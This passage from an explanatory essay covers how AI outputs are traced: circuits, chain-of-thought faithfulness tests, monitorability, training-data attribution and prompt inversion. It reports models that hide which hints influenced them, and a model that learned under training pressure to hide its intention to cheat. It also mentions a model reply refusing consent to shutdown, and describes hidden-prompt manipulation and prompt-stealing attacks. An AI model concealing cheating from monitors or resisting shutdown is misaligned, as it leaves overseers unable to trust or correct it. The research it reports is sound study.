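When a graph passes its tests, other graphs might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because more than one algorithm fitted the same network and the same algorithm could fit different parts of it. The toy network of Hadad and colleagues has the same problem, since it contains both a direct and a roundabout circuit.

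Nobody can list every candidate for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there are signs of the problem there too, because the graph depends on which substitute is used. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer version with an older type that handles each layer separately, using a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. The older type gives a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the model really does build up the signal in stages, the graph leaves out those stages. The researchers say their method may be unfaithful to the model in this case.

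An explanation may not have to be unique to be useful, as Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest. If an engineer wants to stop the support model from escalating harmless cases, she can use any circuit that correctly predicts what happens when she changes it.

Experiments can eliminate some of the candidate accounts. For example, an account of the Dallas sentence that included only the direct route from Dallas to Austin would fail the test with California. This works when the candidates predict different results and the test is precise enough to distinguish them, which current tests on groups of features often aren't. Sometimes several accounts are also true at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated, so there may be no single path to "Austin".

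The choice between candidate circuits matters to the refund customer only if they disagree about which facts of her case made the difference. If one circuit uses the amount and another uses her tone, and both pass the tests, the company can't honestly tell her which of the two made the difference. It can still change the amount and run her case again, and that result won't depend on which circuit it chose.

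### Learning from a model without tracing its moves

People may also learn from a model's internal features without tracing any single output. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players didn't already have.

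Researchers studying AlphaZero treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They found candidates by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero selected with ones it had searched and rejected. They kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and teachable, meaning that another network could learn it from examples. The second condition removed patterns that were real but could not be taught.

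Four grandmasters then solved positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and finally solved new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle.

The grandmasters saw no attribution graphs and couldn't have explained any of AlphaZero's moves in terms of its weights. They learned from examples, as the retoucher did, but Schut and colleagues had used the network's internal activity to choose those examples. Chess also made it easy to check what the grandmasters had learned, because their moves could be compared with AlphaZero's. A writer who studied a model's suitcases in the same way might learn what makes letters likely, but she would have no comparable way to check whether she was right.

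## Tracing an output to the model's stated reasoning and to its training data

Attribution graphs require access to a model's weights. People without that access usually either read the model's own account of its reasoning or look for the texts it learned from. The refund customer might ask the support model why it sent her case to a supervisor, and a reader of the bus driver story might wonder which novel the letters came from.

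### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Companies train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which make up the reasoning tokens that users may never see. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the stated steps match the mechanisms the model used.

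The chain of thought can help cause the answer, because each of its tokens becomes input for the next forward pass. If the support model writes "the refund is over $200, so a supervisor should approve it", everything it writes afterwards depends partly on that sentence. But the later text also depends directly on the complaint, so the customer's angry tone may have changed the decision even if the reasoning never mentions it.

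Researchers can test how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half of its reasoning missing, the answer didn't depend on that half. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

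### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness checks whether the reasoning leaves out a cause that the researchers planted themselves.

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
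4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

According to Young, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with six kinds of hints, using questions from two standard exams for AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned this in less than 2 percent of cases.

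Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 models whose weights are public. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used two automatic methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as faithful.

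| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes it is C | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists C as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods disagree most about the professor's opinion, perhaps because a model can mention it and then present the same answer as an independent conclusion. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgment, but a judge that checks whether the answer depended on the opinion may not. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of twelve with Claude as the judge, at 68.3 percent, and first with the other method, at 98.9 percent.

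DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, with Claude as the judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the tests. So neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Model size explained very little of the difference in scores between models.

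Some of the answers counted as influenced by the hint may also have changed by chance. Young set the temperature to zero, but commercial servers can still give different answers to the same prompt, and on a hard question a new answer may happen to match the hint. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test counts it as unfaithful, even though the hint didn't affect the answer.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That may be too strong, since multiple-choice answers are normally short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway, but the effect is the same for a customer who sees only the answer.

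The hint test also covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so a model could acknowledge the professor every time and still leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, for instance by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. A model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different, sensible-sounding argument for each answer, at least one of those arguments probably isn't what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests, but they were not entirely faithful.

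### Good enough to monitor

A company that wants to catch a model cheating may not need a fully faithful chain of thought, only one that reveals the cheating. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of evaluation, one of which uses interventions, as the hint test does. It warns that monitorability may be fragile when companies change their training methods or build larger models. OpenAI later released much of the test material and added results to its reports on earlier models so that people can follow the trend. In September 2026, it said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

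*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has coverage if it contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output. Several leading models scored high on both, though the researchers say their measure doesn't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

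Legibility and coverage don't guarantee faithfulness, because a clear and complete argument can lead to the right answer even if the model reached that answer in another way.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph contained two main parallel routes. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave the answer. When asked how it had got there, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is clear and complete, and following it gives 95, but it doesn't match the routes in the graph.

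The model was trained on many explanations of addition that people wrote for other people. It had to learn its own method for adding in a single forward pass, and nothing in training required its explanation to match that method.

People also give plausible but wrong accounts of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about why people choose things, without observing the actual cause.

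*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) draws a similar comparison with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right half of one patient's brain, he got up and walked. The left half, which controls speech, hadn't seen the word, but he confidently explained that he wanted to get a drink.

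These comparisons fit Haiku's account of its addition quite well, because the answer came first and the explanation second. They fit a chain of thought less well, because it comes before the answer and can change it, whereas the shopper's explanation can't have affected which stockings she chose. Šekrst regards a chain of thought as a verbal product, a bit like a press release, that was never the model's own reasoning. This seems too strong for difficult problems. Šekrst also cites evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires more computation, as one would expect if a single forward pass can't solve it.

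A model's account is also easier to check than a shopper's, because researchers can rerun the model without the hint. But the way companies train a model can make its stated reasoning unreliable evidence. Šekrst describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which too much training pressure on a model's chain of thought taught it to hide its intention to cheat while still cheating.

Models may have some limited access to their own internal states. In another experiment that Šekrst discusses, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into models' internal activity, and some models detected and named it. But models also reported concepts that nobody had inserted. A reader can't tell which reports are accurate without examining the model's internal activity.

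A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis. If the support model's stated reason for escalating the refund customer's case is the amount, the company can check this by rerunning the case with a lower amount. It can also delete the sentence about the amount from the chain of thought and let the model continue from there.

### Resemblance and removal

A reader who asks which novel the letters came from may want to know which documents in the training data resemble the story, or she may want to know whether the story would have been different if the company had left a particular document out. A search can find resemblances, but answering the second question requires knowing how training would have gone without that document.

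Researchers test these abilities separately. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. It also describes retraining tests, in which researchers train new models on random parts of the data and check whether the method predicted those models' outputs.

### Finding matching passages

The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models, so it can search everything a model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per response.

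The developers achieved this speed by sorting every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. For each position in the response, it finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs word for word in the training data, then discards any stretch contained in a longer one.

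Many of these matches are ordinary phrases, so the program keeps only the most distinctive. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. For the bus driver story, that would be 67 stretches. It then shows up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many relevant words they share with the prompt and response.

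In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the sentence "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The sentence was therefore not new, and the model could have learned it from the fan fiction, but the match doesn't establish that it did. The sentence is short and natural and may well occur in other documents, so it might still have appeared if the institute had removed the fan fiction and trained the model again. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for the claims in it.

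The tool can also miss a true source, because it only finds exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, which interrupted the matches. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, the true source no longer ranked first, and OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method. A novel about a box of diaries in an attic could likewise have contributed to the letters in the suitcase without sharing a sentence with the story.

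### Estimating what a document changed

The direct way to measure a training document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the outputs. Doing this for every document in OLMo's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model.

The method first calculates how to change each weight slightly to make the output more likely. This gives a list of numbers, $g_{\text{output}}$, with one entry per weight. Doing the same for a training document *z* gives $g_z$, the direction in which learning from that document pushes the weights. If $g_{\text{output}}$ and $g_z$ point the same way, learning from the document makes the output more likely.

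Some weights are harder to move than others because the rest of the training data holds them in place. A table of numbers called the Hessian, *H*, describes this resistance. Dividing by it, so to speak, gives the estimate:

$$\text{influence of } z = g_{\text{output}}^{\top}\, H^{-1} g_z.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and raising either one makes the letters more likely at the same rate. One novel pushes the first weight up by 2, and another pushes the second up by 2. Without *H*, the novels would have equal influence. If the second weight resists change ten times as strongly as the first, the novels' influences are 2 and 0.2.

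The formula relies on several approximations. It calculates the effect of a tiny change in a document's importance, then scales that effect up linearly to estimate the effect of removing the document. It also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights, which large models don't reach. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the result as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence counts for slightly more, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would produce.

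*H* is also far too large to store for a model with 52 billion weights, because the table would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced it with a simpler version that handles the layers separately and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. This let them apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights; the previous record was 300 million. They still had to leave out the attention weights and search only part of the training data, usually at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens.

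### A little from very many

In one example, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For their smallest model, with 810 million weights, these passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

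These passages share few words with the reply, so a search for exact matches would have missed them. A passage can also resemble the prompt and reply but have little influence. Passages had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply, and reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing.

In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1 percent of training passages contributed between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But there were millions of passages, so that 1 percent still included tens of thousands, and each one contributed very little.

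An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. Across eight outputs of the 52-billion-weight model, no passage reached 1, and values above 0.1, which raise the probability by about a tenth, were rare. At one bit per character, a 20-word sentence has about 120 bits, or 83 in the units used here. It would take more than 800 passages with an influence of 0.1 to reach that total. This estimate is crude because the effects of many documents don't simply add up, but Grosse and colleagues also conclude that the outputs they examined came from the collective contributions of many examples.

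One would expect this from how training works. Each document changes the weights slightly, and all later outputs use the same weights. Thousands of stories can make "letters" a little more likely after "suitcase", and the model learns from thousands of other texts how a sentence about opening something usually goes.

### Checking against a second training run

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a more exact calculation of the same small change, not against full retraining, which would have been too expensive. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed documents or gave them more weight.

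Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used small models to make retraining practical. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They selected the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

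The results depended heavily on what the model had to learn. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 percent, though many of the others were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". A simple word search found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time.

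Facts were harder to trace. A model was trained on Wikipedia text that contained reasonable evidence for 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and it got about 660 of them right. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and for less common names every sentence with either one. A second model, trained on the remaining text, got 261 of those facts wrong but still got about 400 right. It also got some facts right that the first model got wrong. Removing Warsaw as a competing answer, for example, could make it easier to pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

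Some evidence probably slipped through the filter, and a model can also guess from related facts or give a common answer. But for many facts, the model would have given the right answer without any of the sentences the researchers removed, so finding a training sentence that states a fact is weak evidence that the model's answer depended on it.

In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences that the influence functions ranked as most influential mentioned just one of the two names, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this partly to a correction in their method that favours very short texts.

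Larger models show a similar pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and that the 500 most influential documents included one supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a word search was better than their influence method at finding documents that state a fact. Influence functions may still be working correctly, because the document that states a fact most clearly may not be the one that taught it to the model. But their rankings need further tests before anyone has reason to trust them.

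Even retraining may not settle what a single document did. Suppose two websites carry the same short story about a suitcase full of letters. Removing either copy changes almost nothing because the other remains, but removing both might lead the model to write about a suitcase full of money instead. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. If the letters disappear from the model's story after a company removes one novel and retrains, the company would have to repeat the training several times to find out whether the novel was the reason.

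A long match can still be strong evidence of a source. If the bus driver story contained three paragraphs from a novel word for word, and the search found them only in that novel, coincidence would be very unlikely, and a court or a publisher would hardly need an influence score. This kind of search cannot identify a source for the single word "letters", because a very large number of documents may each have made that word slightly more likely.

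## What the person who receives the output can reconstruct

Someone who comes across the bus driver story online usually has only its text, about a thousand words. He doesn't see the prompt, the standing instructions added by the company running the model, or any rewriting of the prompt before it reached the model. He also doesn't know the seed, how many other stories the writer generated and threw away, or what she changed by hand before posting this one.

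The discarded attempts are the hardest to recover because they leave no trace. Suppose one person types "bus driver opens locked suitcase" into an image generator and posts the first picture, which happens to use seed 4711. Another person types the same words, looks at 500 pictures and posts her favourite, which also happens to use seed 4711. If both use the same model on a server that reproduces its results exactly, the two files are identical. The second person added about nine bits of information by choosing one picture out of 500, perhaps with great care, but even a complete record of the run that made her picture wouldn't include the other 499.

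### Different instructions, identical text

Control engineers call a system observable if someone who sees only its outputs can work out its internal state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are observable. ("Feelings" is their half-joking label for internal activity that never shows in the output.)

Some models have no memory apart from the text they read and write. A reader who has all of that text and the model's weights can recompute every internal number. The reader can't do this when a company hides part of the input.

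Liu and colleagues measured this effect by giving two models 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long and followed by a visible sentence. The models always picked the top-scoring token, so chance played no part. Many of the hidden prompts led to exactly the same text, even over 100 tokens. The largest group with identical text contained 35 percent of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. Within such a group, the model's internal numbers differed from run to run, but a reader would have seen the same words.

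Someone who can choose the visible input can narrow down what the hidden prompt might be. Liu and colleagues searched for an input that would make GPT-2 respond differently to each of 1,000 hidden prompts. With the input they found, the largest group of prompts that still produced the same response was about 1 percent of the total, which leaves around ten candidates. That input consisted of numbers that don't correspond to words, so no customer could type it.

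They also showed how a company could exploit this. They constructed a hidden input for LLaMA-2-7B that left the beginning of its answer to "Are large language models dangerous?" unchanged but then directed the reader to a website they had chosen, with no warning in the earlier text.

These models are old and small, and a single token is a tiny instruction. A full page of instructions will usually change the text more, which gives a reader more evidence about what the instructions were. But there are also far more possible pages than possible tokens, so the reader has more candidates to rule out.

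### Guessing the prompt

Researchers have nevertheless had some success at working backwards from outputs to prompts. Morris and Zhao (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to the next token often contain enough information to recover a hidden prompt. When a service returns only text, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by querying it many times. The refund customer could try this because she can keep writing to the support model, but the reader of a posted story has no model to query.

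Other methods use only finished answers. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from many answers to it, typically 64. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) reduced the number to five. The method in *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one, which makes its task the closest to an ordinary reader's.

They train a small model to write backwards. The target model first generates a text starting from each token in its vocabulary. They then reverse the order of the tokens in these texts and train the small model to continue them. After further training on 400 real prompts and their answers, the small model can start from the end of an answer and continue past its beginning into the prompt.

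This method scored 65 out of 100 for exact matches in a test with 100 prompts and a very small target model, Qwen3-0.6B. That is probably not the share of prompts it recovered whole, because a perfect copy would score 100 on both exact matches and overlapping tokens, and the overlap score was slightly lower, at 64. On answers from LLaMA-2-7B, the exact-match score fell to 17, though similarity in meaning stayed at 84. So the backward model often recovered a prompt's general meaning but much less often its wording. The training prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, far shorter than a company's standing instructions.

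Suhail and colleagues count a prompt as a success if it leads to a similar answer, even if nobody typed that prompt. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to block all the prompts that produce a harmful text, but it won't satisfy a reader who wants to know what the writer asked for.

A reader can easily guess that the prompt for the bus driver story mentioned a driver and a suitcase, but it is harder to tell whether it also asked for the letters. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the prompt requested letters or left the contents open. The open prompt leads to letters in 18 runs out of 30, and the specific one almost always does. Finding letters in the story then raises the chance that the writer asked for them from 50 percent to only 62.5 percent. An item the model rarely puts in a suitcase without being asked would be stronger evidence of a request, but people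 rarely request such items either. The calculation also requires knowing how often the model produces each item, and the reader may not even know which model wrote the story.

### Recovering the seed of a picture

Someone who receives a generated picture may be able to recover its seed. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied images on CivitAI, a website where people share generated pictures. They estimate that their program could find the seed for about 95 percent of these images, taking 140 minutes per image.

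This works because the finished picture keeps characteristics of the static it started from, and because many programs use fewer seeds than they appear to. One common method of generating the static ignores all but 32 bits of the seed, so a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. With a full 64 bits, the same search would take over a million years at the same speed. The attacker also needs the image model and must know the settings, which rules out commercial models that companies keep private.

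Knowing the seed makes it much easier to find the prompt. A program can generate pictures from candidate prompts and keep the candidates whose pictures come closest to the original. But a new seed can change a picture more than a new phrase does, so with the wrong seed even the right prompt may produce a picture that doesn't match the original. In one example, the method that Mächtle and colleagues developed recovered the original prompt, "A dog", while an earlier method that ignored the seed produced "An alien".

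The search for a prompt still needs shortcuts, because a 40-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000⁴⁰ combinations, according to *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). The paper's practical goal is to find a prompt that reproduces the look of the picture and still works after the thief swaps in another subject. Such a prompt is enough to copy a style, but a viewer may learn little from it about how the picture came about.

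### The numbers inside the model do determine the prompt

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that practically all models of the usual design are injective, meaning that different prompts always lead to different internal numbers at the last token. This result seems to contradict all of the above.

The proof concerns the distance between the internal numbers that any two different prompts produce. This distance depends very smoothly on the weights. A function that smooth is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Training starts from random weights, which have zero chance of landing exactly on a set without volume.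 They also prove that ordinary training steps don't move the weights onto such a set.

Real computers round their numbers, which could make different prompts produce the same internal numbers. The researchers therefore also checked for this in practice, comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found no matches. They then wrote a program that recovers a prompt one token at a time, by trying tokens in the first position until the internal numbers match, then moving to the next position. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

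None of this helps someone who sees only the text, because the program needs the model's internal numbers at every position (768 per position in GPT-2 small). The model turns these numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) argues that the complete list of probabilities also determines the prompt. The information is therefore lost only when a token is picked, since the reader sees just that token, which carries far less information than the list. For example, "Is Paris in France?" and "Is seven a prime number?" produce different numbers inside the model, but the answer to both is "Yes."

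The theorem matters more to companies that store a model's internal numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that these companies are in effect storing users' exact words and should have the same data-protection duties as if they stored the text itself.

### Recognizing that a machine made it

A recipient may not know a model was involved. According to *Unlimited Editions* (2025), studies have found that people identify AI-generated art only slightly more often than they would by guessing. In a larger experiment that Microsoft published in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images and were right 62 percent of the time.

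*AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a survey in which 100 people marked the parts of generated images that looked artificial to them. The researchers distinguished flaws in the image itself, such as an odd texture, from things that make no sense in the scene, such as an object floating in the air. Better image models produce fewer of both, so people who rely on these clues will have to keep learning new ones.

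A longer, more detailed prompt may also make it easier to tell that a machine made a picture. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), 200 people each looked at 60 pictures, of which a third were real photographs, a third were generated from short prompts and a third were generated from long ones. They found the pictures made from long prompts easier to spot than those made from short ones.

Practice seems to help people a great deal in recognizing generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people who often use ChatGPT for writing judge 300 articles, about half of them written by models. The majority vote of five of these people was wrong about only one article. Their experience helps them with text roughly as a retoucher's does with pictures. Most readers have less experience, though, and newer models' text may lack some of the patterns that made older models' text recognizable. Recognizing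 that a story was generated also doesn't show whether the writer asked for letters.

### Seeing through a picture

In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of Karl Marx actually sees Marx, whereas someone who looks at a painting of him doesn't. A painter paints what she believes is in front of her, so if she wrongly believes that Marx has a scar, the painting will show one. A camera records what is in front of it, whatever the photographer believes.

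A generated picture of Marx seems similar to a photograph because, as Magnus (2023) observes in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, its resemblance to him doesn't depend on what the user believes. Someone who has no idea what Marx looked like can type his name and get a picture with the right beard. So if independence from someone's beliefs were enough for transparency, we could see Marx through the generated picture too.

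Magnus's blog post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, finds a solution in a later part of Walton's essay. Walton imagines a machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene. The description doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, yet reading it clearly isn't seeing the scene. Walton explains the difference by the mistakes people make. Someone looking at a house may confuse it with a barn because the buildings look alike, while someone reading about a house may confuse it with a horse because the words look alike.

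An image generator does the reverse of Walton's machine, and it can make the verbal kind of mistake. When Magnus asked Midjourney for "Karl Marks", the results included a street scene, a jar of ointment and a scruffy man in glasses. Magnus also mentions generators that draw fruit when the prompt asks for an orange color scheme.

This test may not last, because a language model that rewrites prompts can correct the spelling before the image model receives it. A better reason to deny that we see Marx is that the picture isn't connected to how he looked on any one occasion. If he had shaved before being photographed, the photograph would show it. The generated beard comes from weights that many pictures shaped, combined with what the model learned about beards in general. We can't see the bus driver in a generated picture either, because the driver doesn't exist.

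A viewer can sometimes infer part of the instruction from the picture. The fruit, for example, suggests that the prompt contained the word "orange". But the viewer gets no such clue when the model does its job well.

### Supplying an intention

A reader may feel sure that a text means something without knowing where it came from. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) coined the title word for people's tendency to attribute intentions and an inner life to generative AI because it handles language so well. They trace this tendency partly to opacity. A user who can't reconstruct what produced an answer is like someone at a magic show who knows there is a trick and is enchanted anyway.

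De Santis and Rizzi compare this impression of understanding to the reactions to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Many users credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy. Current models can keep up the impression over much longer and more varied conversations. De Santis and Rizzi call the moment when it fades "a-noosemia".

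The reader of a generated story doesn't know how the text was produced, meaning the sequence of forward passes and random draws, or why the suitcase contains letters and not money. When the author is human, people rarely ask how the text was produced, and they explain the letters by a purpose, for example that she wanted the driver to discover a lost love. In a generated story, the only explanation for the letters may be the weights and a random number, and in that case a reader who supplies a purpose has invented it.

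*Noosemia* is an exploratory work that starts from personal experiences and anecdotes. It doesn't measure how common the tendency is or test whether opacity causes it. A reader who suspects an intention may also be right. A person did ask for the suitcase, and if she read thirty versions and kept this one because of the letters, they are there on purpose, even though she never typed the word. But the reader can't tell which details someone chose, so he would be wrong to assume that all of them were chosen.

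### What a label adds

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to disclose some of the information that recipients lack. Chatbot providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Generator providers must, as far as technically feasible, add marks that software can detect to the text, images, sound and video their systems produce. An amendment in July 2026 gave providers a few extra months to add these marks if their generators were already on the market.

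The people and organizations that use such systems have duties too. They have to disclose deepfakes, which are generated or altered pictures, recordings and videos that could pass for authentic. They also have to disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A short story about a bus driver wouldn't need a visible notice.

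A mark can be a pattern hidden in an image's pixels or a text's word choice, or a signed record attached to the file. A signed record can hold more information, such as which tool made a picture and how it was later edited, but a screenshot of the picture won't include it. Paraphrasing a text can weaken a pattern in its word choice.

Even if the mark on a generated picture survives, the recipient can learn very little from it about how the picture was made. Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to disclose the prompt, the hidden instructions, the seed or the number of attempts. A picture made from a five-word prompt would carry the same label as one that someone spent an evening choosing from many attempts, or one that its maker mostly drew herself and partly generated.

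### A right to an explanation

People usually have more at stake in a decision about them than in a story, and European law gives them stronger rights over such decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

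*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before those dates.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions with serious effects. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what this right requires. A company in Austria had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient.

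The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

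The technical results on explanation also favour a comparison with one alternative over a full record. If a company using a language model can't keep the random seed the same for such a comparison, it has to run both versions many times, because a single changed result may come from random sampling.

The refund customer probably can't use either right. Refunds aren't among the uses that Article 86 covers, and a supervisor will decide her case, so the decision isn't fully automated.

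### Who can answer which question

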